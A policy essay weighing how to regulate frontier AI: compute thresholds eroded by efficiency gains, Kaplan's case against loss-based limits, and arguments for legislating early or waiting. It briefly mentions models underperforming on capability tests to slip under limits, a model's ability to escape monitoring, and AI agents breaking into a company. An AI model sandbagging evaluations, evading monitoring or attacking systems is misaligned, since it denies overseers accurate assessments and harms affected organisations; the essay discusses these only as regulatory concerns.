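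A limit on capability growth would be very hard to enforce from test scores. Suppose CAISI told a company not to exceed twice its earlier pace. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was consistent with any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a company at 1.5 times could appear to have broken the limit, and one at 2.5 times could blame its result on measurement noise.

Limits on inputs seem more practical. An inspector can check how much computing power a company devotes to training, or whether a person has to approve an experiment, without estimating the slope of a trend. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing three such measures: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic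 supplied the first figures itself but planned to let outside evaluators verify them. Input limits become less effective when better methods produce faster progress from the same inputs, a problem that has already affected the oldest trigger.

### The training-compute trigger

Many AI rules cover only models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵.

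The attraction of such a number is that a company can calculate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it afterwards without arguing about benchmarks. It also spares small developers. The problem is that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example of a normal year in Anthropic's policy, then after t years a model needs only

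10²⁶ / 3ᵗ operations

to match one that needed 10²⁶ at the start. By December 2026, a little over three years after Biden's order, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴. On this assumption, even a trigger of 10²⁵ in 2026 would be looser than 10²⁶ was in 2023. The calculation is rough because efficiency doesn't improve at the same rate for every ability, but any steady improvement eventually defeats a fixed number.

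In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, warning that focusing on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law tells a state department to recommend each year whether to update that definition, but the legislature would have to make the change.

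*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that the trigger is out of date. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. As backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, that total includes the later stages of training. A reply there adds that, because Kaplan said only "most", the Mythos and Fable models may have used more. The trigger may therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models, which makes the disclosure weaker evidence against it than some readers assumed.

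IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said reliance on this compute trigger had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. An incident-reporting law is of little use if the model responsible doesn't count as a frontier model, so a weak compute trigger also weakens rules that seem to depend on something other than compute.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently, which gives the proposal some credibility. But a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of efficiency gains if efficiency triples annually, and 15 months if it improves sixfold. The European law has a better remedy. It lets the European Commission designate a model below the law's threshold as posing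 systemic risk if other evidence supports it.

### Kaplan's case for measuring capability

Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

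Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, and it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, that ten-point gain is eight months of progress that a limit on loss would have missed. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

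Loss can also mislead in the other direction. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's capability scores didn't speed up to match, and researchers haven't agreed on why. Companies also calculate loss on different collections of text, so a limit that applied to all of them would need a shared test.

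The limit could also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, because they couldn't lower their loss any further. Kaplan warns that this could create new alignment and safety risks. Anthropic proposes combining evidence about the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and AI's share of the work of developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes.

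This is a convincing argument against relying on loss alone, but measuring capabilities directly also has problems. A company can estimate compute and loss in advance, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Many tests are also too easy for the best models, and a company facing a limit on capability would benefit if its model underperformed when tested. A sensible rule could use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what restrictions they need.

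### Acting on the trend

The main argument for acting early is that legislation moves more slowly than AI. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, makes this argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He writes that AI is advancing "far more rapidly than we originally assumed" and that Congress has already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

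Congress's record supports him on the speed of legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if the SAFE draft passed, most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 18 months is five doublings, so a time horizon of 16 hours would grow to 512 hours, or about three working months. Even at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would grow to about 110 hours. If a legislature waits for a model with a horizon of a working month before it starts drafting, models will be much stronger by the time its law applies.

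The best reply is that a longer time horizon isn't itself a danger, and that the trend doesn't show which harm legislators should prevent. OpenAI's staff foresaw in 2019 that language models would keep improving, but they were wrong about which misuse would matter most and when. A detailed law written then would probably have focused on fake news and missed AI agents that hack other companies. This is a good reason to keep early laws general, but a much weaker reason to delay creating a regulator, training its staff and giving it access to the companies, since those steps take time and would be useful whichever danger came first.

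### Waiting for a demonstrated danger

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the case for waiting in 2023, when he told the Financial Times that debating existential risk was very premature until someone had a design for a system that could rival even a cat at learning. On this view, rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet will rest on wrong guesses about how it works.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that policymakers should favour measures that help across many possible futures, such as stronger defences and incident reporting. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting who can build powerful models, could do damage if the forecast of superintelligence is wrong, because such measures would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less resilient.

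Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong by large amounts in both directions. The expert panel described earlier expected much slower progress in 2026 than METR then measured, while some people had expected much faster progress in 2025 than GPT-5 delivered. These errors don't favour waiting, because a government that assumes progress will be slower than expected is also relying on a forecast.

Opponents of early rules also worry that governments seldom withdraw them. AI policy in the United States has so far given little support to this worry. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its compute trigger, on his first day in office, and his administration abandoned the diffusion rule four months after the Biden administration published it. However, both were executive measures, and Congress would find it much harder to repeal a statute that created a new agency. An expiry date would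 make outdated rules easier to remove, as would requiring the regulator to justify its thresholds again every two years.

The strongest objection to waiting for a demonstration is that the demonstration could be a catastrophe. It may also fail to settle the argument. In July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company. Sceptics had asked for this kind of evidence, yet people still disagree about how much it should change the law.

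Part of that disagreement is about how much danger a government must show before it can act. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, but it would need strong evidence about one particular model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies that Congress should act on.

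A high bar is reasonable for blocking a product outright, which can cost a company a lot of money and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The bar should be lower for requiring tests, outside monitors or better security, because a mistake there does far less harm. Anthropic declared its research-acceleration threshold met based on what it expected from future models. If a forecast is enough for a company to tighten its own safeguards, it should probably be enough for a government to start inspecting them.
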